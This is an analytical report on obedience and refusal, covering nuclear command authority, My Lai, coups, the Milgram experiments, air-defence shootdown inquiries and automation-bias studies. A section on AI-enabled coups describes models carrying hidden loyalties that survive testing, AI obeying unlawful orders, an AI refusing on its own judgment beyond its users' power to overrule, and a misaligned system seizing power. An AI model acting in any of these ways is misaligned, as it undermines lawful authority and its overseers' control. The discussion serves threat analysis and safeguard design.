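The president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike began as a restraint on the military. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a history for the Federation of American Scientists, shows that President Truman had little to do with the order to bomb Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, drafted the order, and the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved it. Groves later described Truman's part as "one of noninterference". On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. The army chief of staff replied that nobody was to drop it on Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told the cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

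In 1948, when nuclear weapons still had no locks, Truman refused to hand them to the armed forces, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. That September, the National Security Council formally gave the president the decision to use them. Presidential control still protects against a general who wants to start a nuclear war, and a reform that spread authority among several commanders could weaken that protection.

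Today's defenders of sole presidential authority mostly argue that a response must be fast. If a second person had to agree, an enemy could try to prevent the response by killing or isolating that person. Presidents have also resisted giving allies a veto. Truman repeatedly refused to promise Britain a say, and the consultation guidelines that NATO adopted in 1962 applied only "if time permits".

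The need for speed is a much weaker argument for giving the president sole authority over a first strike, when no missiles are on their way. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, considers limits on first use possible but expects the bills now before Congress to fail. One obstacle is that some allies rely on an American promise that could include using nuclear weapons first. Even under attack, a president can wait, since submarines would survive to retaliate. Sole authority therefore seems defensible for retaliation, despite a real risk of error, but hard to defend for a first strike. Polls suggest that 61% of Americans are uncomfortable with sole authority.

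### My Lai

No American president has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, so the evidence on refusal comes from smaller crimes that unfolded more slowly. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers of Charlie Company entered the South Vietnamese village of My Lai expecting to fight an enemy battalion. They met no resistance but killed hundreds of unarmed people, mostly women, children and old men. The US Army counted 347 dead, and a Vietnamese memorial lists 504. Lieutenant William Calley ordered his men to shoot groups of villagers and shot many himself.

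Several soldiers at My Lai would not shoot. Robert Maples and Harry Stanley, for example, later testified that they had refused direct orders from Calley to fire. Their refusals prevented almost none of the killing because other soldiers did the shooting, much as other launch centres could take over from a missile crew that refused to launch.

Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot from another unit, stopped some of the killing at My Lai. He saw the bodies from the air, landed between a group of American soldiers and villagers hiding in a bunker, and told his two crewmen to fire on the soldiers if they fired on the villagers. He then persuaded other pilots to fly about ten people to safety. His report of the killing went up the chain of command and apparently led to an order to stop.

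Thompson did not answer to Calley, had not spent weeks losing friends alongside Calley's men, and had his own machine guns and radio. His better view doesn't explain why he acted differently, because Calley's men could also see that the villagers were unarmed. Thompson could physically get in the way of the killing, whereas a refusal from inside the company only meant one fewer man shooting.

The aftermath gave later soldiers little encouragement to refuse unlawful orders. Officers hid the massacre for more than a year, until a former soldier, Ron Ridenhour, wrote to Congress and the Pentagon. Calley was the only person convicted, and he served about three and a half years, mostly under house arrest. An appeal court rejected his defence that he was following orders, because a person of ordinary sense would have known that such orders were unlawful. A senior congressman said Thompson was the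 one who deserved punishment. The army gave Thompson a medal for heroism 30 years after the massacre.

### Leipzig, Moscow and Seoul

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's communist government, facing perhaps 8,000 police, soldiers and militia. A militia commander had threatened in the local newspaper to defend socialism with weapons if necessary. The acting party chief in the district, Helmut Hackenberg, called Berlin for instructions, and Egon Krenz, a member of the national leadership, promised to call back. With the crowd approaching, Hackenberg ordered the forces to pull back and act only to defend themselves. By the time Krenz called back to agree, the march was largely over.

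Historians have not found a clear order to shoot in Leipzig that day, although people often describe the event as a refusal to shoot. East German leaders seemed to want force but did not want to say so, and local officials declined to use it. Some of those officials had already joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. The size of the crowd probably mattered as much as anyone's conscience, since 8,000 men could have dispersed it only with great violence.

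One officer's refusal can fail to stop an order. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing to enforce martial law. Other officers led them instead, and soldiers killed hundreds of people or more. A military court sentenced Xu to five years in prison.

In Moscow in 1991, the people giving the orders had doubtful authority. On 19 August the head of the KGB, the defence minister and several other officials confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home and sent tanks into the capital. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's elected president, held out in the parliament building with thousands of supporters outside. Alpha, the KGB's commando unit, prepared to storm it during the second night. Its officers concluded that they could take the building but would kill a great many people, and they refused to attack. Army commanders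 stalled, and the defence minister withdrew the troops the next day, by which time three protesters had died.

Once the coup had failed, every officer involved had a reason to describe hesitation as refusal, so the details are hard to trust. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) offers a less heroic explanation of why coups fail, arguing that officers mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win because a fight within the army is the worst outcome for all of them. If so, either a single visible refusal or a convincing display of control by the plotters can change many other officers' decisions.

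On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's lawfully elected president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, the election commission and the main opposition party. Parsons (2025), in *Obedience to Civilian Authority Is Dangerous Too*, recounts how legislators and other citizens blocked the soldiers' way. Prosecutors say that Yoon ordered the military to break in and open fire if necessary, which he denies. Soldiers broke windows and entered the Assembly building but did not force their way into the chamber, where 190 legislators voted unanimously to end martial law. Some special forces soldiers bowed in apology as they left.

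At least three generals appear to have helped plan the operation, so the reluctance came largely from the lower ranks. Many soldiers obeyed slowly rather than refusing, which was enough because the legislators needed only about two and a half hours.

In all three cities, the leaders needed large numbers of men who could see the people they might have to kill, and delay helped the leaders' opponents. A missile crew sees only a short coded message, and other crews can act within a few minutes.

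### The Soviet biological weapons programme

People find it harder to refuse an order when carrying it out means years of ordinary work. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing biological weapons. It then expanded its secret weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

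The chain of command enabled the misuse instead of preventing it. The political leadership approved the work, ministries funded it, and security officers restricted staff in each laboratory to the information they needed. Many employees could believe they were working on defence. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head and moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he had been convinced the Americans were secretly doing the same.

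In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and work on biological weapons continued. Western governments learned the full scale of the weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. The programme's scientists had years to reconsider, while a launch crew has minutes, but they never faced a single moment when refusing would obviously have prevented something. Pasechnik's disclosure, though about 15 years late, had more effect than any known refusal inside the programme.

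### How often people obey

These cases are famous because of how they ended, so they can't show how common refusal is. Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, tried to measure obedience directly. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), 40 men from the New Haven area each sat at a machine with 30 switches marked from 15 to 450 volts. An experimenter told them to give another volunteer a stronger shock after every wrong answer. The shocks were fake, and the other volunteer was an accomplice who pounded on the wall at 300 volts and soon stopped answering.

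If a participant hesitated, the experimenter used up to four scripted prompts, such as telling him that the experiment required him to continue. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, and 26 of the 40 men (65%) went to the end. Students Milgram had asked beforehand expected about 1% to do so.

Milgram's later variations are more useful for designing safeguards. When two accomplices posing as participants refused to go on, only 4 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts. When two experimenters openly disagreed, everyone stopped. But when someone else pressed the switch and the participant had only a supporting task, 37 of 40 stayed to the end. Nearly everyone between a president's order and a missile launch has a supporting task, such as confirming a code or passing on a message.

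Gina Perry, who studied Milgram's recordings and papers for *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012), found that the experimenter often went beyond the four prompts and that many participants suspected a trick. In Milgram's survey, only 56% said they had fully believed the shocks were painful, and Perry and colleagues (2020) found that those who believed it were more likely to stop. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that people continued because they thought they were helping science, noting that the prompt most like an order worked worst. Burger (2009) repeated the experiment up to 150 volts, the point at which the learner first demanded to be let out in some of Milgram's versions, and 70% were willing to continue. High compliance is therefore fairly well established, but it is less clear that participants were obeying orders to hurt someone. Milgram's 65% figure is also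 a poor estimate of how many soldiers would obey, because soldiers know the harm is real and can go to prison for refusing.

Cross-national data cover real conflicts but do not record individual choices. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Security forces defected in about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns and about a third of the successful violent ones. Soldiers seem more willing to abandon a government when the crowd is not shooting at them, as in Leipzig and Seoul.

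Some of this correlation must arise because soldiers desert governments that are already losing. Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns had no recorded defection, so governments can also fall for other reasons, such as strikes or lost allies. The data still suggest that leaders cannot assume their forces will obey.

### The American dispute over unlawful orders

American service members must obey lawful orders and refuse plainly illegal ones. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, courts may presume that an order is lawful, and a subordinate disobeys it "at the peril of the subordinate". The presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. A soldier who doubts an order has good reason to obey it, because wrongly refusing can lead to prison, while wrongly obeying can usually be defended unless the illegality was obvious.

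In November 2025 Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain, and five other Democrats in Congress released a 90-second video telling service members they could refuse illegal orders. President Trump had sent National Guard troops into American cities and ordered strikes on boats that the administration said carried drugs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Leans to Mark Kelly Free-Speech Claim in Hegseth Fight*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the video "reckless and seditious" and moved to reduce Kelly's retired rank and pension. Prosecutors tried and failed to indict the lawmakers in February 2026, according to States United's *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026).

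The government relies on a Supreme Court case about Howard Levy, an army doctor convicted by court-martial during the Vietnam War for urging soldiers to refuse to go. The Court held that military discipline justifies speech limits that would otherwise be unconstitutional, and the government says this applies to retired officers too (Reason, 2026). The government's lawyer also argued that the video, taken together with Kelly's other statements, undermined obedience, according to NTD's *Appeals Court Appears Likely to Reject Hegseth’s Claim Against Sen. Kelly*.

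Kelly's side answers that the video restated the law and named no order or operation. On 12 February 2026, Judge Richard Leon temporarily blocked the punishment, writing that the government had "trampled on Senator Kelly's First Amendment freedoms" (Michigan Public, 2026). At the appeal hearing on 7 May, two of the three judges seemed likely to side with Kelly and the third with the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*.

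Kelly has the stronger argument about what the video says, since nobody in it tells troops to disobey a lawful order. The video's vagueness helps him in court but makes it less useful to a sailor, who already knew that illegal orders exist and needs to know whether the order for this strike is illegal.

Parsons, a philosopher, argues for a broader duty to refuse than the law imposes. He accepts that the South Korean soldiers' orders were not patently illegal, since the soldiers could not have known that night that the declaration of martial law was defective. But he argues that they had a duty to refuse anyway, because a politically neutral military cannot let a president use it to eliminate the opposition. His critics Kori Schake and Jason Smith worry that such a duty invites officers to judge the constitution for themselves, which is how some coups begin, and that Parsons is too vague about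 when it applies.

Parsons concedes some of the vagueness but limits the duty to passive refusal, with the soldier accepting punishment afterwards. That limit answers much of the worry about coups, because a soldier who stays in the barracks is not seizing power. The case for a wider right of refusal is strongest when the orders are to use force at home, because a government can usually survive soldiers wrongly refusing to storm a parliament but may not survive them wrongly refusing to defend against an invasion.

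### If machines replace the soldiers

Hackenberg's police and the troops in Seoul could refuse because their leaders needed them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, a paper for the research institute Forethought, argue that AI could end that dependence and let a small group, or even one person, take over a country. Their reasoning has roughly these steps:

1. Anyone who seizes power illegally has needed many people to cooperate, from soldiers who occupy buildings to officials who keep the state running.
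2. Those people sometimes refuse, and leaders who expect refusal may not try.
3. AI systems will become able to do most of this work.
4. Governments will give it to them, because the systems are cheaper or better and rivals are adopting them too.
5. The systems will obey whoever controls them, even when an order is unlawful.
6. Courts, legislatures and rival forces will not make up for the lost check in time.

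The paper describes several ways AI could come to serve a would-be ruler. A head of state could openly insist on military systems loyal to the office-holder. A developer could give a model a hidden loyalty that survives testing and passes into later models trained with its help. A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and persuade on a scale nobody else could match. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson begins with how coups work without AI, the part of the subject where history matters most.

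This history supports the claim that plotters need cooperation, but it only partly supports the claim that people withhold it. Charlie Company and the Soviet scientists mostly obeyed. Even so, an unreliable check can matter when an order needs many people's cooperation. Suppose an unlawful order must pass through eight officers in turn, and each has a one in five chance of refusing it. If they decided independently, the order would get through about 17% of the time. If software that always obeys replaced seven of them, the order would get through 80% of the time. Real officers watch one another, so the true numbers would differ, but a plotter still gains by having fewer people to persuade.

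Software is replacing people in some of these jobs sooner than in others. The army exercises with Maven suggest that a small team can now do the work of a very large targeting cell, which leaves far fewer people who might object to a target list. Machines are much further from being able to clear a parliament room by room. But a coup would not require replacing everyone. It might be enough to automate surveillance, logistics and a few armed units around the capital, if the remaining soldiers then concluded that resistance was hopeless. On Singh's account of coups, that belief would be a major reason the coup succeeded.

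The most important claim seems to me to be that AI systems will obey unlawful orders, and whether they do depends on how they are designed. Developers could train a system to refuse, and it would not fear prison or want to please its commander. It might have done better than most of the men at My Lai. But copies of one model share the same training, so a flaw or a hidden loyalty would affect thousands of them at once, whereas the soldiers in Moscow could disagree with each other. Seoul would also have been hard for such a system, because the order came from the elected president in legal form and the system would have had to recognise within minutes that the declaration was defective.

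A machine that refuses orders on its own judgement also poses a danger, because its refusal may be wrong and its users may be unable to overrule it. Parsons's limit for soldiers would help here too, since a system that only declines to act is much less dangerous than one that tries to stop the person giving the order.

Critics can also point out that the plotters' opponents would have AI. Courts could use it to examine orders faster, and rival parts of the state could use it to detect a plot. That is reassuring if access is widespread, but much less so if one office or company has far more advanced systems. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* raised a different problem: the plotters would have to trust the AI with power while having few humans left to control it, and a misaligned system could take that power for itself. This risk is a reason for a leader not to attempt a coup, but it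 makes an attempt by someone who ignores it worse for everybody else.

Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and prevent any one executive from using the strongest systems without others knowing. They also propose that governments require military AI to follow the law and buy it from several suppliers, so that a single corrupted model could not control every force. Some companies already limit what armed forces may do with their models. Checks for hidden loyalties are the least certain of these measures, because testing might miss a well-hidden loyalty.

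Keeping people in the units that could seize a capital is cruder, but it depends less on unproven technology. It would make the units somewhat less efficient, and the people would need real work to do, because a soldier who only watches machines storm a building can't do much to stop them by refusing. Nuclear policy can also require a human decision without keeping anyone who could refuse the order. As Dumbacher describes, the United States and China agreed in 2024 that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons. A president could keep that promise while sending an order to fully automated launch centres, which would have no crew to refuse it.

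## Accident investigations: operators supervising automated air defences

Air-defence crews have supervised partly automated weapons for decades. Inquiries into their worst mistakes record, sometimes second by second, what information the machines gave and how people responded. Most of the victims were airline passengers and friendly pilots whose aircraft the crews had mistaken for attackers.

### How a crew and a machine share the decision

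An air-defence radar detects an object and follows it as a numbered track, and the computer measures its height, speed and course. The equipment also sends a radio query, which an aircraft's transponder should answer with a code. This "identification friend or foe" (IFF) check is far from conclusive, because transponders fail and warplanes can send civilian codes. The software or an operator then classifies the track, and someone has to decide whether to fire.

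Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only when an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight, so they can intervene from when the track appears until just before impact. Against a fast target, that window may be a minute or less.

Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, learned that its designers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is crowded and mistakes are more likely. He complains that the automatic mode is nearly all or nothing and gives operators few chances to influence an engagement. When the army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use this mode. Crews turned it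 on in the 1991 Gulf War because people couldn't complete the steps to intercept a ballistic missile in time. The army came to rely on it, although Hawley had warned against this in 1992.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later, the cruiser shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

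Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which produced the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The ship's Aegis combat system, which links its radar, computers and missiles, had recorded the flight on tape, so Fogarty could compare the data with what the crew remembered.

| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
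|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing throughout, nearly 13,000 feet at launch | Descending, about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Transponder | One code, of the type airliners use | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Route | Inside the airway, about three miles off its centre | Veering into an attack position |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas, but his IFF equipment kept querying the airport for almost 90 seconds because the area it queried did not move with the track. A military plane on the ground there could have answered, since atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The operator announced that the track was an F-14. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the airline schedule but missed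 Flight 655, partly because the room was dark, the time zones differed and the flight was late.

In about the last minute, a petty officer began calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his own display showed it climbing. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was so sure of an attack that he unconsciously changed the data to fit. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that he had confused the altitude with the range, which was falling. Three colleagues supported the petty officer's report, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that they had reached that view independently.

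The officer advising Captain Will Rogers on air threats passed the report on without looking at the display in front of him. Rogers had known about the aircraft for only about four minutes and was mostly watching the gunboats. He had moved this trusted adviser out of the usual air-defence post and replaced him with an inexperienced officer. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought this change had removed a double check. Another officer jumped up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it.

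Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal, but Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because even a climbing aircraft could attack from nine miles away and this one had ignored repeated warnings. Crist's view seems more likely. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but held back because the ship had detected no fighter radar, so he was still weighing evidence against an attack. Crowe was also not a neutral judge. He had at first told the public that the plane was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor, and the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that all of these claims were wrong.

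The Navy's records don't support the claim in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The paper uses the case as an example of harmful algorithm aversion. But Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", and its radar operators could not tell how big a contact was. The ship's first label for the track was "unknown, assumed enemy", and a crew member later tagged it as an F-14.

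Aegis had the plane's correct altitude, speed and identification code. The code alone could not have shown that the plane was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft had used civilian codes too. The plane's steady climb was better evidence, but the large screens that Rogers and his advisers watched could not show altitude. Someone had to read it from a smaller text display, and at the critical moment one adviser relied on a colleague's spoken report instead. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. He recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, and an IFF query that followed the selected aircraft.

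### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq made nearly the opposite mistake, accepting incorrect classifications by the system. Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men on board.

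The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad. Programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world rather than those Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The aircraft didn't answer the IFF query, most likely because of a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode. The inquiry counted this as a contributing factor, but if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, the codes would have made no difference.

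The crew could not easily get a second opinion. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

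Commanders responded by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before firing. This safeguard failed in April, when radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired, destroying a US Navy F/A-18 and killing the pilot. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all taken the jet for an Iraqi missile. If the same interference had misled them all, their agreement was weak evidence that it was one.

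The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's record in the invasion. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. The board blamed the shootdowns partly on IFF equipment that performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and on weak links between Patriot and other air defences. It also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks, whereas crews faced nine missiles among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support this.

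Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or only about 1 in 20,000. But it engaged just 11 targets that it had classified as missiles, including those two aircraft, so nearly one engagement in five was a mistake. The share was this high because real attacks were so rare, as with nuclear warnings. An operator who had known these figures would have had good reason to hesitate over any single track, though hesitating over a real missile could have led to many deaths.

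### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defence crews waited for the Americans to strike back. A few hours later, Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran. A Revolutionary Guards crew operating a Tor short-range missile system shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied responsibility for three days.

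Iran's civil aviation investigators later reported that the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it, which left its bearings wrong by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport therefore appeared to be approaching the city from the south-west. The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. The procedures did not allow an operator who couldn't reach the centre to fire. He still fired a missile less than a minute after trying to report, and a second about 30 seconds later.

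The misalignment explains why the airliner appeared in the wrong place, but not why the operator took it for a cruise missile when it was climbing and its transponder was working. Canadian government experts who reviewed the evidence in 2021 found no sign of a plan to destroy an airliner. They blamed the crew and also senior officials, partly because the officials had left the airspace open. Iran was investigating its own armed forces, so its account of the lost message deserves some caution.

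In this report's terms, the launch was both an honest error and unauthorised use. A lock that needed a code from the coordination centre would have prevented it, but would also have left the crew unable to fire at a real cruise missile while communications were down. The always/never dilemma therefore applies to small missile launchers as well as to nuclear arsenals.

No single rule about trusting machines would have saved all these aircraft. The Vincennes crew acted on mistaken beliefs when the ship's computers held better data. The Patriot crews needed to doubt their system's output but lacked the training and outside information to do so. In Tehran, the air defence unit could not reach the people who might have recognised an airliner. The crew that shot down the Tornado also had communications problems, so a working link to someone with a wider view of the airspace might have helped in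 both cases. Such a link did little on the Vincennes, because the admiral Rogers consulted could not check the ship's data himself.

### How the operator's job shrank

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air-defence systems and studies four shootdowns in detail, including the ones above. It argues that armed forces have handed one task after another to machines until operators mostly watch, with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". An operator may do almost nothing for hours, then have seconds to spot an error in an opaque process. One Patriot general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

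Nobody formally decided that this amount of human control was enough, but Bode and Watts think everyday practice has made it seem normal. They think this could weaken any future treaty on autonomous weapons, because at least 89 militaries already use air-defence systems. They propose requiring operators to understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, to know enough about the situation, and to be able to question the machine's choice as well as abort an attack. The crew that shot down the Tornado would not have met most of these requirements, because they had little training on false alarms, a poor picture of the airspace and a minute to think.

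Patriot's history fits the argument well. In less than 20 years, its automatic mode went from something crews were told to avoid to the normal way of engaging missiles. The Vincennes case fits less well, because people did much of the identification and the captain turned the firing key. Bode and Watts also chose cases that ended in disaster, so those cases can't show that crews with older, more manual equipment made fewer mistakes.

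Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, warns against assuming that more human control is always safer. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot's hands stay off the control stick because the computer sets the angle more reliably than even an elite pilot. However, a catapult launch is much the same every time, while the task of telling an airliner from a fighter during a battle varies much more, and no computer in these cases had proved reliable at it.

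In both Patriot shootdowns, the system had classified an aircraft as a missile. This exposes a flaw in the compromise of letting machines fire at ballistic missiles, which leave people too little time, while requiring human approval for anything that might have a pilot. Under that rule, whether a person had to approve the shot would have depended on the computer's mistaken classification.

### Who takes the blame

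The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She argues that blaming the nearest human operator for a failure they could barely control protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisations behind it.

An army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready before the F/A-18 was shot down, because he did not abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and reflected hindsight, since the crews had done what the army trained them to do. Similarly, after the destroyer John McCain hit a tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, the US Navy first blamed the crew. Later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software, as Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) recounts. Ding traces the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns to flaws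 in how the armed forces buy and develop software.

The term "crumple zone" fits the Vincennes only partly. When Fogarty's findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the sailors. Yet Fogarty recommended no punishment. Crist gave the air-warfare adviser a private letter of censure, and the defence secretary had it withdrawn. The adviser also had more control than the term implies, because he could have seen that the aircraft was climbing if he had glanced down. He deserves some of the criticism, and so do the designers who left altitude off the main screens.

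In 2023, an Iranian military court sentenced the commander of the Tor crew, who had fired without permission, to 13 years in prison and nine other people to between one and three years. But many of the victims' families regard the trial as a sham that protected more senior people, including those who had kept the airport open on a night when Iran expected an attack.

### The shots nobody fired

These inquiries don't show how often operators correctly stopped an attack. If Patriot's software labelled friendly aircraft as missiles only twice in the 2003 invasion, the human check failed every time. If the software made that error 200 times and operators held fire 198 times, they caught 99% of the errors, and the same two shootdowns would be evidence of a very good check. The Defense Science Board's public summary doesn't give the number of errors. Hawley mentions reports of close calls in 1991,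 but these are anecdotal.

Fogarty's report contains a little of the missing evidence. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial flights. No American ship shot anything down that month, but the figures don't show how often a captain came close to firing. The high share of military aircraft may also help explain the crew's error.

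The frigate Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, was also tracking Flight 655. Two of its crew recognised the plane as a regular flight that sailors associated with pilgrims to Mecca, and the frigate's captain judged that it was no threat. His decision was easier because the plane was not heading for his ship. By the time the Vincennes fired, he had turned his attention elsewhere. Investigators recorded his correct judgement only because the Vincennes had shot the plane down.

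Armed forces could measure how well operators perform by keeping the logs from uneventful days and counting every refused recommendation. They would still have to work out which refusals were right, and that is easier when a friendly aircraft lands safely than when an unknown one flies away. For now, the public mostly hears about the failures. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both aviators ejected safely. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that US Central Command acknowledged the shoot-down the same day.

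## Controlled experiments on people who supervise or take advice from machines

In an experiment, researchers decide in advance when the machine will be wrong, so they can count how often people overrule it correctly. The air-defence inquiries could not show this, because nobody counted the shots that crews held back.

### The flight simulator

Much of this research follows a design that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) used in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a waypoint. Half the students had to notice all 100 events unaided. The other half had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. The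 experimenters told this second group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

In an experiment described in Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, some students used an aid that stayed silent at six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without the aid missed 0.18 (3%). Researchers call this an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction. The students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

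Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) said the difference should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Skitka's figures imply that students with the aid responded correctly to about 11 more of the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer of the 12 it got wrong. That exchange is worthwhile if a mistake means a late radio call, but if the 12 events were airliners that software had labelled as missiles, 11 extra correct responses elsewhere would hardly make up for the loss.

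The students relied on the aid too much even though they underrated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka's next experiment, which bears on the two-person rule, used 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs who shared the monitoring. The pairs did not make significantly fewer errors of either kind. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no significant difference, and neither did telling students during training that they must verify. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce missed events. The result for pairs needs some caution because the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to work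 on, although a second officer in a busy headquarters usually has other work too.

Professional pilots are also prone to these errors. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make some pilots in a simulator feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful people to begin with. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected signs that had never appeared, rather like the petty officer on the Vincennes who reported a descent.

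### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Participants learned which features to look for and practised five times with feedback. They then made ten identifications, with either ten or seven seconds for each. After most of their answers, they received advice and could change the answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", with a note that the source had either undergone extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it. Half of the advice, chosen at random, was wrong.

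People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. They had a 25% chance of doing so, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. If they are right, a short course on AI could make officers more trusting, and they might need much longer training to become discerning.

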